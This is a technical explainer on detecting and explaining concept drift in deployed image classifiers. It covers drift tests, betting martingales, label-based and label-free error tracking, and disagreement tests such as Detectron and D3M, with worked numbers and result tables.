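An operator given a list of flagged images must still work out what they have in common. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder and colleagues propose explaining the classifier that separates old images from new ones, using general-purpose tools for explaining classifiers. They first cluster the flagged images in each window separately and pick a typical image from each cluster, so that the operator doesn't have to look through hundreds of similar images.

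One such tool, LIME, highlights the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. It makes many altered copies of the image, records how the classifier's predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results. Hinder and colleagues tried it on a stream in which every image contained a vertical line before the drift and a horizontal line after it. Some images were crosses, which contain both lines and so appeared both before and after the drift. LIME correctly associated pixels along the vertical midline with "before" and pixels to the left and right of it with "after".

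Highlighting part of an image shows where the drift is but not what changed. If LIME highlights a fox, the colour of its fur may have changed, or foxes may have disappeared from the stream. A counterfactual explanation is more informative, because it shows the image next to a similar one that the classifier would assign to the other window. In a stream of handwritten digits, sevens and eights replaced ones and threes, while fours stayed the same. The method picked out only the digits that had drifted, and tended to pair ones with sevens and threes with eights.

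For photographs, an image generator can create the counterfactual. Hinder and colleagues simulated a zoo's webcams with pictures of dogs, cats, hamsters, wolves and foxes, and replaced the red foxes with gray ones. The generated counterfactuals changed the fur's colour and left the animal's posture almost unchanged. But the generator used ImageNet's classes, which distinguish red foxes from gray ones, and Hinder and colleagues doubt it would do as well with other kinds of drift. Fish-Head would be a harder test, because fish facing left and fish facing right belong to the same class.

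Both tools explain one image at a time. *Conceptualizing Concept Drift* (Roberts, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the whole stream instead. The method cuts the images into patches and uses a pretrained network to find ten recurring visual features, or concepts, in each window, such as the head of a white wolf. It then hides one concept at a time in each image to see which most influences the classifier's prediction. A chart shows a typical patch for each concept and how often that concept was the most influential before and after the drift.

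In one stream of 500 photographs, white wolves and gray foxes replaced red wolves and Arctic foxes. Among the chart's leading concepts, those that occurred only before the drift showed the body of a red wolf and the head and fur of an Arctic fox, while those that occurred only afterwards showed white wolves and gray foxes. Two concepts appeared in both windows and showed the faces of a timber wolf and a red fox, which had not drifted.

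Roberts and colleagues also checked how much information the chart loses. They dated each image using only its most important concept, and compared the results with those of the full classifier, a random forest. Over 50 runs on each kind of stream, the forest was right for 82% of images in the food stream and 79% in the wolf and fox stream, compared with 79% and 77% for the single concept. The concepts come without names, so the operator has to recognize from the patches that one shows a white wolf's head or another a gray fox's body.

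## Can weak evidence be added up over time?

Comparing two windows checks for drift at only one moment, so the monitor has to repeat the test as the stream continues. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, and hourly tests at the 0.05 level produce more than one a day on average, even on a stable stream. Tests on overlapping windows share most of their images, so their false alarms tend to come in clusters, but they still occur eventually if the stream never ends.

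A Bonferroni correction can't solve this, because it requires knowing the number of tests in advance and a stream can run indefinitely. The monitor could instead use a stricter significance level for each new test, such as 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for the kth test. These levels never add up to more than 0.05, however long the stream runs. But after a month of hourly tests the level would be about 0.0000001, and a permutation test would need more than ten million shuffles to reach it.

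Testing each window separately also discards evidence. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images as new or old and gets 55 right, which has a p-value of 0.18. If this happens in six windows in a row, none of the six results is significant on its own. Pooling the windows gives 330 correct guesses out of 600, which has a p-value of 0.008.

### Using a whole block of images

DAWIDD, which Hinder and colleagues published in 2020, takes one block of consecutive images and tests whether an image X depends on its arrival time T, so it needs no boundary between old and new images. According to *One or two things we know about concept drift*, the method makes two tables, one of how similar each pair of images looks and one of how close together they arrived. It subtracts the row and column averages from each table, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The total is large if images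 that look alike also tend to arrive together. A permutation test gives the p-value.

Suppose a block has four images, two of kind A and two of kind B. Images of the same kind count as similar, and images in the same half of the block count as close in time. After the subtraction, every entry in both tables is 1/2 or −1/2. If the images arrive in the order A, A, B, B, the tables agree in all 16 entries and the total is 4. If they arrive in the order A, B, A, B, the tables agree in eight entries and disagree in eight, so the total is 0.

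DAWIDD makes few assumptions about the drift, so it can detect gradual or repeated changes that a badly placed boundary would average away. However, it needs more data.

ShapeDD, from 2021, keeps the two windows but tracks how the distance between them changes as they slide along the stream. Suppose each window holds 100 images and the distribution changes abruptly at image 1,000. By image 1,050, half of the current window comes from the new distribution, and the distance (here the square root of MMD²) has reached half its peak. It peaks at image 1,100, when the boundary between the windows lies on the change, and is back to zero by image 1,200. Apart from random variation, any abrupt change produces a triangle 200 images wide with windows of this size.

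To find the triangle, ShapeDD subtracts the average of the previous 100 distances from the average of the latest 100. The result turns from positive to negative when the triangle is complete. ShapeDD then counts back 200 images and runs an ordinary MMD test with the boundary at that point. This requires far fewer tests than checking every position, and each test has the boundary in the best place. But the alarm comes about 200 images after the change, and gradual drift or several changes in quick succession don't produce a triangle.

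The survey compared these methods on artificial streams of 750 points, mostly with five dimensions. ShapeDD did particularly well on streams with one abrupt change, although it uses the same MMD test as a much weaker competitor. For streams with several changes, the survey recommends methods like DAWIDD. Neither DAWIDD nor ShapeDD localizes drift, and both run one test after another, so their false alarms add up too.

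### A bet on every image

A betting method gives a guarantee that covers the whole life of the stream. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. In each round, a coin toss decides whether a classifier sees the latest image from the stream or an unused reference image. The classifier guesses which kind it saw, and the monitor bets a tenth of its wealth on that guess at even odds. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.9.

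If nothing has changed, the classifier can't do better than chance, so the average factor is 1 and the game is fair. Statisticians call the wealth in such a game a test martingale. Ville proved in 1939 that the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A player who stops on reaching 20 is still playing a fair game, so the average final wealth can't exceed 1, as it would if more than one player in 20 reached 20. The monitor can therefore check the wealth after every image and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

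After drift, suppose the classifier is right 55% of the time. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 = 0.0050

per image. An alarm requires growth of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 600 images. At 52% accuracy, the best stake is 4% of the wealth, the growth is 0.0008, and the wait is about 3,700 images.

If the accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the best stake is a share 2ε of the wealth. Wealth then grows at a rate of about 2ε² per image, and the wait for an alarm is about 1.5/ε² images. Halving the edge over chance therefore quadruples the wait, from 150 images at 60% accuracy to 600 at 55%, and from 3,700 at 52% to 15,000 at 51%. These are typical figures, and individual streams vary widely. At 55%, half of all streams would raise an alarm within about 460 images, but one in ten would take more than 1,200.

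The wait can be much shorter if the monitor stakes more on confident guesses. In the factory example, suppose a classifier always recognizes the brass and steel screws, which appear on a tenth of the parts, and guesses at random on everything else. It is right 55% of the time. If the monitor bets only when a screw appears, and stakes 90% of its wealth, each screw multiplies the wealth by 1.9. Five screws are enough for an alarm, and they turn up in about 50 images.

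Betting also removes the need to split the data into training and test sets. The classifier has to make each guess before it is given the answer, but it can then train on that image too.

Betting still needs a score that responds to the change. For the shift of 0.2 standard deviations in 384 dimensions, a classifier given the shift's direction is right 54% of the time and would need about 940 images to detect it. A classifier that learned the direction from the averages of the images seen so far would need at least 9,000. One that used only an embedding's distance from the old centre would be so little better than chance that it would need about 18 million.

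### Betting on ranks

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced conformal test martingales in 2003. These bet on conformal p-values instead of guesses. The monitor gives each new image a score, such as the deployed model's uncertainty, and ranks it among the earlier scores, breaking ties at random. Without drift, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth for each p-value by

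1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is now the bet and can be −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the monitor bets on small p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies its wealth by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all possible p-values is 1, so this game is fair too. The monitor may use only past p-values to choose its next bet, and it can divide its wealth among the three.

The original method adds each image to the reference set after testing it. This keeps the p-values independent, but after a change the reference set fills up with post-change images. If the set held 500 images when the change happened, then after 500 more images half of the set is post-change, and further post-change images look only half as unusual. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that a martingale can't grow at all if the shift is present from the first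 image. Even when the shift came somewhat later, only a small fraction of 50 simulated martingales detected a shift that lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this contamination, but the p-values are then no longer independent, and the wealth can grow without drift if the reference scores happen to be low. Shaer and colleagues proposed a correction in 2026, which Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe as a tax on each bet. For n reference images, the tax per unit staked is proportional to

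√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted risk that the reference set is even less typical than this allows for. The average p-value has to move away from 0.5 by more than this amount before the monitor can profit. With δ = 0.05, that is 0.14 for 100 reference images and 0.043 for 1,000.

The correction for a limited reference set matters most when few images drift. If one image in ten drifts and every drifted image gets the highest possible rank, the average p-value moves by only 0.05. With 1,000 reference images, the correction reduces that signal to 0.007, and a monitor that bets on the average rank would need more than 10,000 images to detect the drift.

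Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating the exact odds. Four reference scores leave five places where a new score can fall, and the first new score is equally likely to fall in each. If it comes out highest, the reference scores are probably somewhat low, so the chance that the second new score also exceeds all four is 1/3 instead of 1/5. In general, the chance that the tth new score falls in a given place is

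(1 + number of earlier new scores in that place) / (n + t).

Bets at these odds are fair even though every image is compared with the same reference set. Kuang and Xia tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. Every photograph after the reference images had one of 15 kinds of corruption at the highest of five levels. The table gives the number of photographs each method needed to detect the change in 80% of trials.

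| Reference images | Exact odds | Growing reference set | Fixed reference set with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

A long stream can't fully make up for a small reference set, because it provides information only about the new distribution, not the old one. For n reference images and a shift of μ standard deviations in a normally distributed score, Kuang and Xia prove that any test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below 0.05 for every distribution has power of at most Φ(√n μ − 1.64). With 100 reference images and a shift of 0.2, the limit is 64%, even if the stream never ends.

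The bet also has to suit the change. In Kuang and Xia's simulations, methods that bet on high or low ranks almost never detected an increase in spread, because it adds high and low scores in equal measure. A bet on extreme ranks detected it almost every time. A monitor can put half of its wealth on each kind of bet and always have at least half of what the better bet alone would have produced. At the growth rate for 55% accuracy, making up that factor of two takes about 140 more images.

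### Detection delay after a quiet period

Most drift begins after a model has worked normally for a long time, and a monitor that bets during that time usually loses wealth. In the coin-toss game, one right and one wrong guess multiply the wealth by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. After 600 stable images, a typical wealth is only 0.05, although a few lucky streams keep the average at 1. A monitor that staked a tenth of its wealth on each of 8,000 stable images would then need about 8,600 more images at 55% accuracy to raise an alarm.

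Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial wealth among all possible starting times and betting each part only from its starting time onward. The part set aside for the image after the 8,000th is only about a millionth of the total, so it has to grow nearly 20 million-fold. Because growth is exponential, this takes at most about 3,300 images at 55% accuracy. The delay increases only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this increase.

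They tested their method on ImageNet photographs with the same 15 kinds of corruption, again at the highest level, using 1,000 clean reference images. The table gives the median delay in images. (The two older methods place no bets on the first 50 images, which explains much of their delay in the first row.)

| Clean images before the change | Divided wealth | Fixed reference set with tax | Growing reference set |
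|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

On 300 clean streams of 8,500 to 12,400 photographs, the new method raised one false alarm, the method with the tax raised none, and the growing reference set raised false alarms on 1% to 3% of streams, depending on its initial size. However, the changes tested were severe and affected every photograph. Digital corruptions, such as heavy compression, were harder to detect. After the longest quiet period, the new method needed 130.5 images to detect them.

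An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can choose a weaker guarantee. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds a new bettor with a wealth of 1 before every image and raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches c. Without drift, the total after t images averages t, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least c images. If a camera takes 1,000 images a day and c is 20,000, false alarms come at most once every 20 days on average. On three collections of ordinary data records, Prinster and colleagues found that the procedure shortened the average delay from 116–190 records to 102–156.

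### Changes that need no alarm

A test martingale grows after any change that affects its score, even a harmless one. WATCH tries to tolerate harmless changes by giving the reference images different weights. If women rise from half of a clinic's patients to three quarters, each reference image of a woman gets a weight of 1.5 and each image of a man gets 0.5. The weighted reference set then has the same mix of women and men as the stream. If nothing else has changed, the p-values are again uniform, and the wealth stops growing.

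WATCH learns the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old images from new ones. A second martingale, which looks only at the images, decides when to start reweighting. If the main martingale raises an alarm but the second doesn't, the relation between images and right answers has probably changed. The main martingale needs those right answers, however, so WATCH can't run on unlabelled images alone. (When labels are available, *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) separates the evidence in another way, with one martingale for the labels and one for the images within each label.)

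Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness. When more than half of the stream was clean and the rest only slightly altered, an ordinary conformal martingale soon raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. WATCH raised an alarm when 70% of the photographs had the strongest alteration. These results are averages over only five runs, so they show that this behaviour can occur, but not how often.

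Seasons cause a similar problem. A camera near a window receives less light every winter, and an alarm in December would be correct but useless. A reference set that covers a whole year doesn't prevent this alarm, because December's images don't look like a random selection from the year. The monitor would have to compare December with earlier Decembers or learn weights for the season.

Gradual drift is harder to detect with a growing reference set, because the reference images change along with the stream. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the slowest drift moved the score by 1.5 standard deviations per 100 images. After 4,000 stable images, their method detected this drift with a median delay of 88 images, compared with 197 for the growing reference set. A lens that gets dirty over several months changes far more slowly, so these delays are a poor guide to how quickly either method would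 detect it.

The guarantee assumes that images are independent, so it can fail on video. Suppose each part appears in ten nearly identical frames, and the classifier makes the same guess for all ten. A correct guess then multiplies the wealth by 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, and a wrong one by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The average is 1.47, so the game is no longer fair, and about 70% of stable streams would eventually raise a false alarm. The monitor can avoid this by betting on only one frame of each part, if successive parts are independent.

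### Why accumulation helps less with localization

Evidence about a stream accumulates with every image, but each image arrives only once. A bet at even odds can at most double the monitor's wealth, so a single image cannot raise that wealth from 1 to 20. To gather more evidence about which images drifted, the monitor has to wait for similar images and test them as a group.

Suppose again that a monitor sorts its images into 20 groups and that drift has affected eight of them. It can tell old images from new ones with 70% accuracy in those eight groups and does no better than chance in the rest. The direction in which each group would change is known, but not which groups have changed. The monitor's overall accuracy is 58%, so betting on the whole stream would lead to an alarm after about 230 images. To find the affected groups, it has to keep a separate wealth for each of the 20 groups and,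 because it runs 20 tests, wait until one reaches 400. An affected group would need about 73 images of its own to reach that level, or about 1,500 images in total.

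## Should a monitor watch the model's errors instead of its images?

An operator who only wants to protect a model's accuracy doesn't need to detect every change in the images. The monitor can track the model's errors and raise an alarm only for a harmful shift, which is drift that increases the error rate beyond a tolerated amount. The error rate is one number however many pixels each image has, so the number of dimensions doesn't affect the power of the test. But someone has to find out which answers were wrong, and in many applications that takes months or never happens.

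### Harmless changes and hidden harm

Many changes that a drift test detects do not harm the model's performance. Kore and colleagues monitored a model that detects 14 findings in chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. They deliberately changed the mix of patients, drawing up to half of a sample of 4,000 images from a single group. For most groups, the model's average ROC-AUC (the probability that an image with a finding scores higher than one without it) stayed about the same. The drift test on images and outputs raised an alarm after a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but only after a 30% increase in patients aged 65 or over.

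Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways and gave them to two classifiers. A test on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the right answer. Using the size of the change in the features worked no better than assuming the average harm done by other alterations, but using the size of the change in the predicted probabilities halved the typical prediction error. Typically, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the outputs studied.

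A model can also become much less accurate when the images change little or not at all, as when a factory tightens its standard for scratches. A change that affects only a few images can be just as damaging. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of parts, and then a new supplier's part, which the model always gets wrong, makes up 3% of the stream. The error rate rises to about 8%. In the earlier example with 384 dimensions, if the embedding of each new supplier's image moves by five standard deviations, the average embedding moves by only 0.15 standard deviations. A chi-square test with 400 images in each window would detect this shift 7% of the time. With labels for the 400 new images, a test on the errors would detect the rise in the error rate about 80% of the time.

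### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a method for labelled streams in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. It has three steps:

1. Label a sample of old images and calculate an upper bound on the old error rate.
2. After each new labelled image, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated increase.

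Each bound can fail, so the operator splits the accepted risk of a false alarm between them, for example 2.5% each. The lower bound has to hold at all times at once, and betting methods like those used for drift can provide such a bound. The new images must be independent but don't have to come from a single distribution, so the guarantee also covers gradual drift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits that had been blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag line, and tolerated ten percentage points of extra error. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the network, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. A second test used CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of artificial fog. For each photograph, the system returned a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered that rate by more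 than the tolerated five percentage points.

### How many labels reveal a rise from 5% to 8%?

With 400 labelled images, a model makes 20 errors on average at the old rate and 32 at the new one. If the monitor raises an alarm at 28 or more errors, it gives a false alarm just under 5% of the time and detects the rise 79% of the time. These figures assume the operator knows the old rate exactly and tests only once.

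For a monitor that checks after every label, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give an approximate formula for the number of labels until the alarm:

ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, Δ is the distance between the new error rate and the alarm threshold, v is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With Δ = 0.03, v = 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 and δ = 0.05, the best setting is λ = 0.29. The alarm then comes after about 620 labels, which would take an inspector who labels 20 images a day about a month.

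In practice, the operator has to estimate the old error rate too. Suppose the model made 50 errors on 1,000 old images. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general-purpose bound, gives an upper bound of 9.3% on the old rate, so a rise to 8% would never trigger an alarm. An exact binomial bound gives 6.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points below 8%. The table uses exact bounds and allows no extra tolerance.

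| When the monitor tests | Old labelled images | New labelled images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Old rate known exactly | 400 |
| Once | 830 | 830 |
| After every label | Old rate known exactly | 620 |
| After every label | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| After every label | 1,000 | 2,700 |

(The single tests have about 80% power. The other rows give the typical wait.)

These numbers also apply only if the error rate is already 8% when monitoring starts. The method tracks the average since the beginning, so a long stable period delays the alarm. If the first 2,000 labelled images had an error rate of 5%, the average would reach 6.5% only after another 2,000 at 8%. The monitor can instead start a new test at every image and raise an alarm when any test does, but this guarantees only an average of at least 1/δ images between false alarms. For that guaranteed average to be 10,000, δ has to be 0.0001,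 and the formula then gives a wait of about 1,900 labels, even if the operator knows the old rate exactly.

### Adding unlabelled images

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels by using a second model to label the rest of the stream. The monitor counts how often the two models disagree, then uses the few true labels to correct this count. Its estimate of the error rate is

error on labelled images + η × (disagreement on unlabelled images − disagreement on labelled images),

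where η determines how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose the deployed model is wrong about 8% of the labelled images and disagrees with the second model on 9% of them. If the two disagree on 10% of the unlabelled images, the estimate with η = 1 is 8% + (10% − 9%) = 9%.

The second model's mistakes affect both disagreement rates equally on average, so they cancel out. The estimate is therefore right on average however poor the second model is, provided the labelled images are chosen at random from the stream. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, because disagreements then tend to coincide with real errors. The method sets η from earlier images, and η is larger when disagreements and errors are more strongly correlated.

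Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using a much larger network as the second model. They supplied one labelled photograph and 15 unlabelled ones at each step, and accepted a 25% risk of a false alarm. The true average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only the labels raised one at about step 800. A method without any labels had not raised an alarm when the experiment ended.

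Fifteen extra images per step shortened the delay by only a fifth. One reason is that the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, and this wider range loosens the lower bound. For the rise from 5% to 8%, even a perfect second model would only reduce the number of labels needed from 620 to 340, according to the formula. If the correlation between disagreements and real errors is 0.8, about 500 labels are needed, and at 0.5 there is no saving.

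### Estimating errors without labels

If no labels are available, the monitor can estimate the error rate from the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 images a confidence of 98% and 20 images a confidence of 70%. If these confidences are accurate, the model should make 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.30 = 7.6 errors, so the estimated error rate is 7.6%. A common variant uses labelled old images to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of old images below it equals their known error rate. The share of new images below that threshold is then the estimated error rate.

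Both calculations assume that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy after the drift as before. If the new supplier's parts are all sound but the model is 99% sure they are defective, the estimated error may fall while the real error rises. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison in which uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the shift increased, whichever method produced them.

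*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a separate model to predict how large the deployed model's error is on each image. Badea and colleagues explain that the method flags images whose predicted error is above a cutoff, which is chosen using labelled old data so that most flagged images really do have large errors. It raises an alarm if the share of flagged images increases significantly. Badea and colleagues built error predictors for their chest X-ray classifiers, but these explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. The researchers therefore don't treat their weak results as evidence against the method, though their attempt shows that useful error predictors can be hard to train.

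The right estimation method also depends on why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with customer records from a music-streaming service. Importance weighting calculates the model's score on old labelled records, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. It assumes that customers with the same records still behave the same way. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, assuming that the records have changed but the customers haven't. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

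| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased half of the activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate. Cameras have the same problem, since darker photographs could come from darker parts or a failing lamp.

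### Training models to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues propose Detectron, a test that measures how easily another model can disagree with the deployed one on new images while staying as accurate on old ones. It trains a copy of the deployed model to label the old training images correctly and to give the new images any label except the deployed model's. The old images take priority. With 20 new images, each disagreement counts 1/21 as much as one correct label on an old image, so 20 disagreements can't make up for one extra mistake on an old image.

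Detectron then sets aside the new images on which the copy disagreed and trains another copy on the rest, up to a total of five. The test statistic is the share of new images on which any copy disagreed. To find the threshold, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times with old images that the model was not trained on. It raises an alarm if the new images produce more disagreement than 95% of these repetitions. Because this calibration accounts for overfitting, Detectron can train and test on the same new images instead of splitting them. However, every test requires a lot of computation because it involves training several models.

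A second version of Detectron compares how uncertain the copies' combined predictions are. The table shows the power of this version and of other tests at the 0.05 level, for different numbers of new images. CIFAR-10.1 is the later collection of CIFAR-10-like photographs, and Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals, which a model checks for cancer.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 | 20 | 50 |
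|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (uncertainty) | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary group of models (uncertainty) | 33% | 52% | 68% | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Deployed model's outputs | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 24% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Classifier trained on old against new | 3% | 4% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 59% |

Detectron does so well with ten images partly because it uses the whole labelled training set, whereas the trained kernel and classifier have to learn the change from very few new images. It can also help with localization, since Ginsberg and colleagues found that the images on which the first copies disagreed tended to be ones the deployed model got wrong.

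Disagreement is still an indirect measure of harm. If two models disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, but it may be the copy rather than the deployed model. Suppose all screws in the training images were brass. One model might recognize them by colour and another by shape, and the two would start to disagree when steel screws arrived. If the deployed model uses shape, the alarm is a false warning of harm, although it correctly indicates that the training images no longer determine the right label. Detectron also assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed, so it can't detect a tightened standard.

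The deployed models lost accuracy under all the shifts in the table, so these results don't show whether Detectron ignores harmless changes. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested a successor, D3M, on both harmless and harmful changes. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-year periods. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the stream, performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change. Both tests used tables of clinical data, not images.

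D3M needs no training images after deployment and trains no new models. The last layer of its network gives a range of plausible scores for each image. The monitor draws many random sets of answers from these ranges and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It then compares this rate with the rates for samples of old images. With 50 new images, D3M detected the change 74% of the time on CIFAR-10.1 and 99% on Camelyon17. Detectron's disagreement version detected it 83% and 96% of the time. But Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a 10% false-alarm rate, while the Detectron figures are for 5%. D3M's results also varied considerably between training runs.

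### What an average error hides

The overall error rate may barely change when errors rise sharply in a small group. If the error rate rises from 5% to 35% for 2% of patients, the overall rate rises only to 5.6%. A single test on all patients would need about 8,500 labelled images to detect this with 80% power, but 11 from the affected group would be enough. The operator has to know which group to check, or test many groups and correct for the number of tests. When Kore and colleagues altered the share of patients from each hospital, overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

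The labelled sample can also become unrepresentative. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because 90% of its patients are men. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, an average of 9.2%. If women become 90% of the patients, the real error rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still shows 9.2%. Labels can drift as well. Kore and colleagues used software to extract theirs from radiologists' reports, so a change in how doctors write reports could affect the labels.

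Different measures of error can also give different results. In Badea and colleagues' study, the change in predicted probabilities was the best guide to harm measured by the Brier score, but it was worse than assuming the average when harm was measured by ROC-AUC or F1.

### Loss and drift

Even an accurately measured rise in error doesn't mean that a better model exists. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that a fixed model's loss (its average error) can change while the best possible model stays the same, or stay the same while the best possible model changes. If scratches that are hard to judge become more common, every model makes more errors, and retraining may not help. If a factory changes its standard so that equal numbers of the model's wrong answers become right and right answers become wrong, the error rate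 stays the same, although a different model would now be better.

Hinder and colleagues define model drift as the case where no single model performs close to the best possible level in both of two periods. They prove that for sufficiently flexible models that predict probabilities, with squared error as the loss, this happens exactly when P(Y|X) changes. For a less flexible model such as linear regression, a change in P(X) can be enough, because a straight line that fits one range of the data may not fit another.

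Tests on the images are also only loosely connected to loss. A standard theorem bounds the new loss by the old loss plus a measure of how far the distribution has moved. For one family of kernel classifiers, this measure is a form of MMD. It can be large even if the drift doesn't affect the boundary between the classes, so it reflects the worst-case increase in loss rather than the likely one.

The probability that a model gives to the right answer is more informative than the error rate because it can fall before the model starts to make mistakes. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these probabilities into bins and compares the counts in two windows with a chi-square test. All the errors go into one bin, so any change in the error rate also changes the counts. However, spreading the evidence over more bins can make a change in the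 error rate alone harder to detect, and the method still needs a label for every image.

### Protecting the model or understanding the change

The best choice of monitor depends on what the operator would do after an alarm.

| Approach | Labels for new images | What an alarm indicates | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tracking | Every image tested | The model has become worse | Protecting accuracy |
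| Prediction-powered tracking | A few | The model has become worse | Protecting accuracy |
| Confidence or predicted error | None | The model has probably become worse, if the assumptions hold | Protecting accuracy |
| Disagreement tests | None | The training data no longer settle the answers | Protecting accuracy |
| Tests on images or general features | None | The camera or the world has changed | Understanding the change |

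Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift test to decide when to pay for new labels. In their hospitals, the arrival of COVID-19 would have triggered a check, which would have found that the model still worked. The hospitals would also have learned that their patients had changed, which matters even if the model is unaffected. This approach misses changes in P(Y|X) that leave the images the same, so the operator should still regularly label a small random sample.

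Researchers have also recently tried to identify the type of shift in medical images. Badea and colleagues describe a method by Roschewitz and colleagues that combines general image features with the deployed model's outputs. It distinguishes changes in how images look, changes in how common a disease is, and combinations of the two.

Badea and colleagues' experiments with two further networks illustrate why both kinds of information are useful. As with the first two classifiers, a test on the features detected every shift that left the outputs the same. But when they shifted the features in directions that affect the outputs, that test detected none of the six shifts, while a test on the outputs detected the four larger ones. A hospital whose model starts flagging more patients would need to know whether the cause is a new scanner, which may require a new threshold, or an outbreak, which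 requires more doctors.
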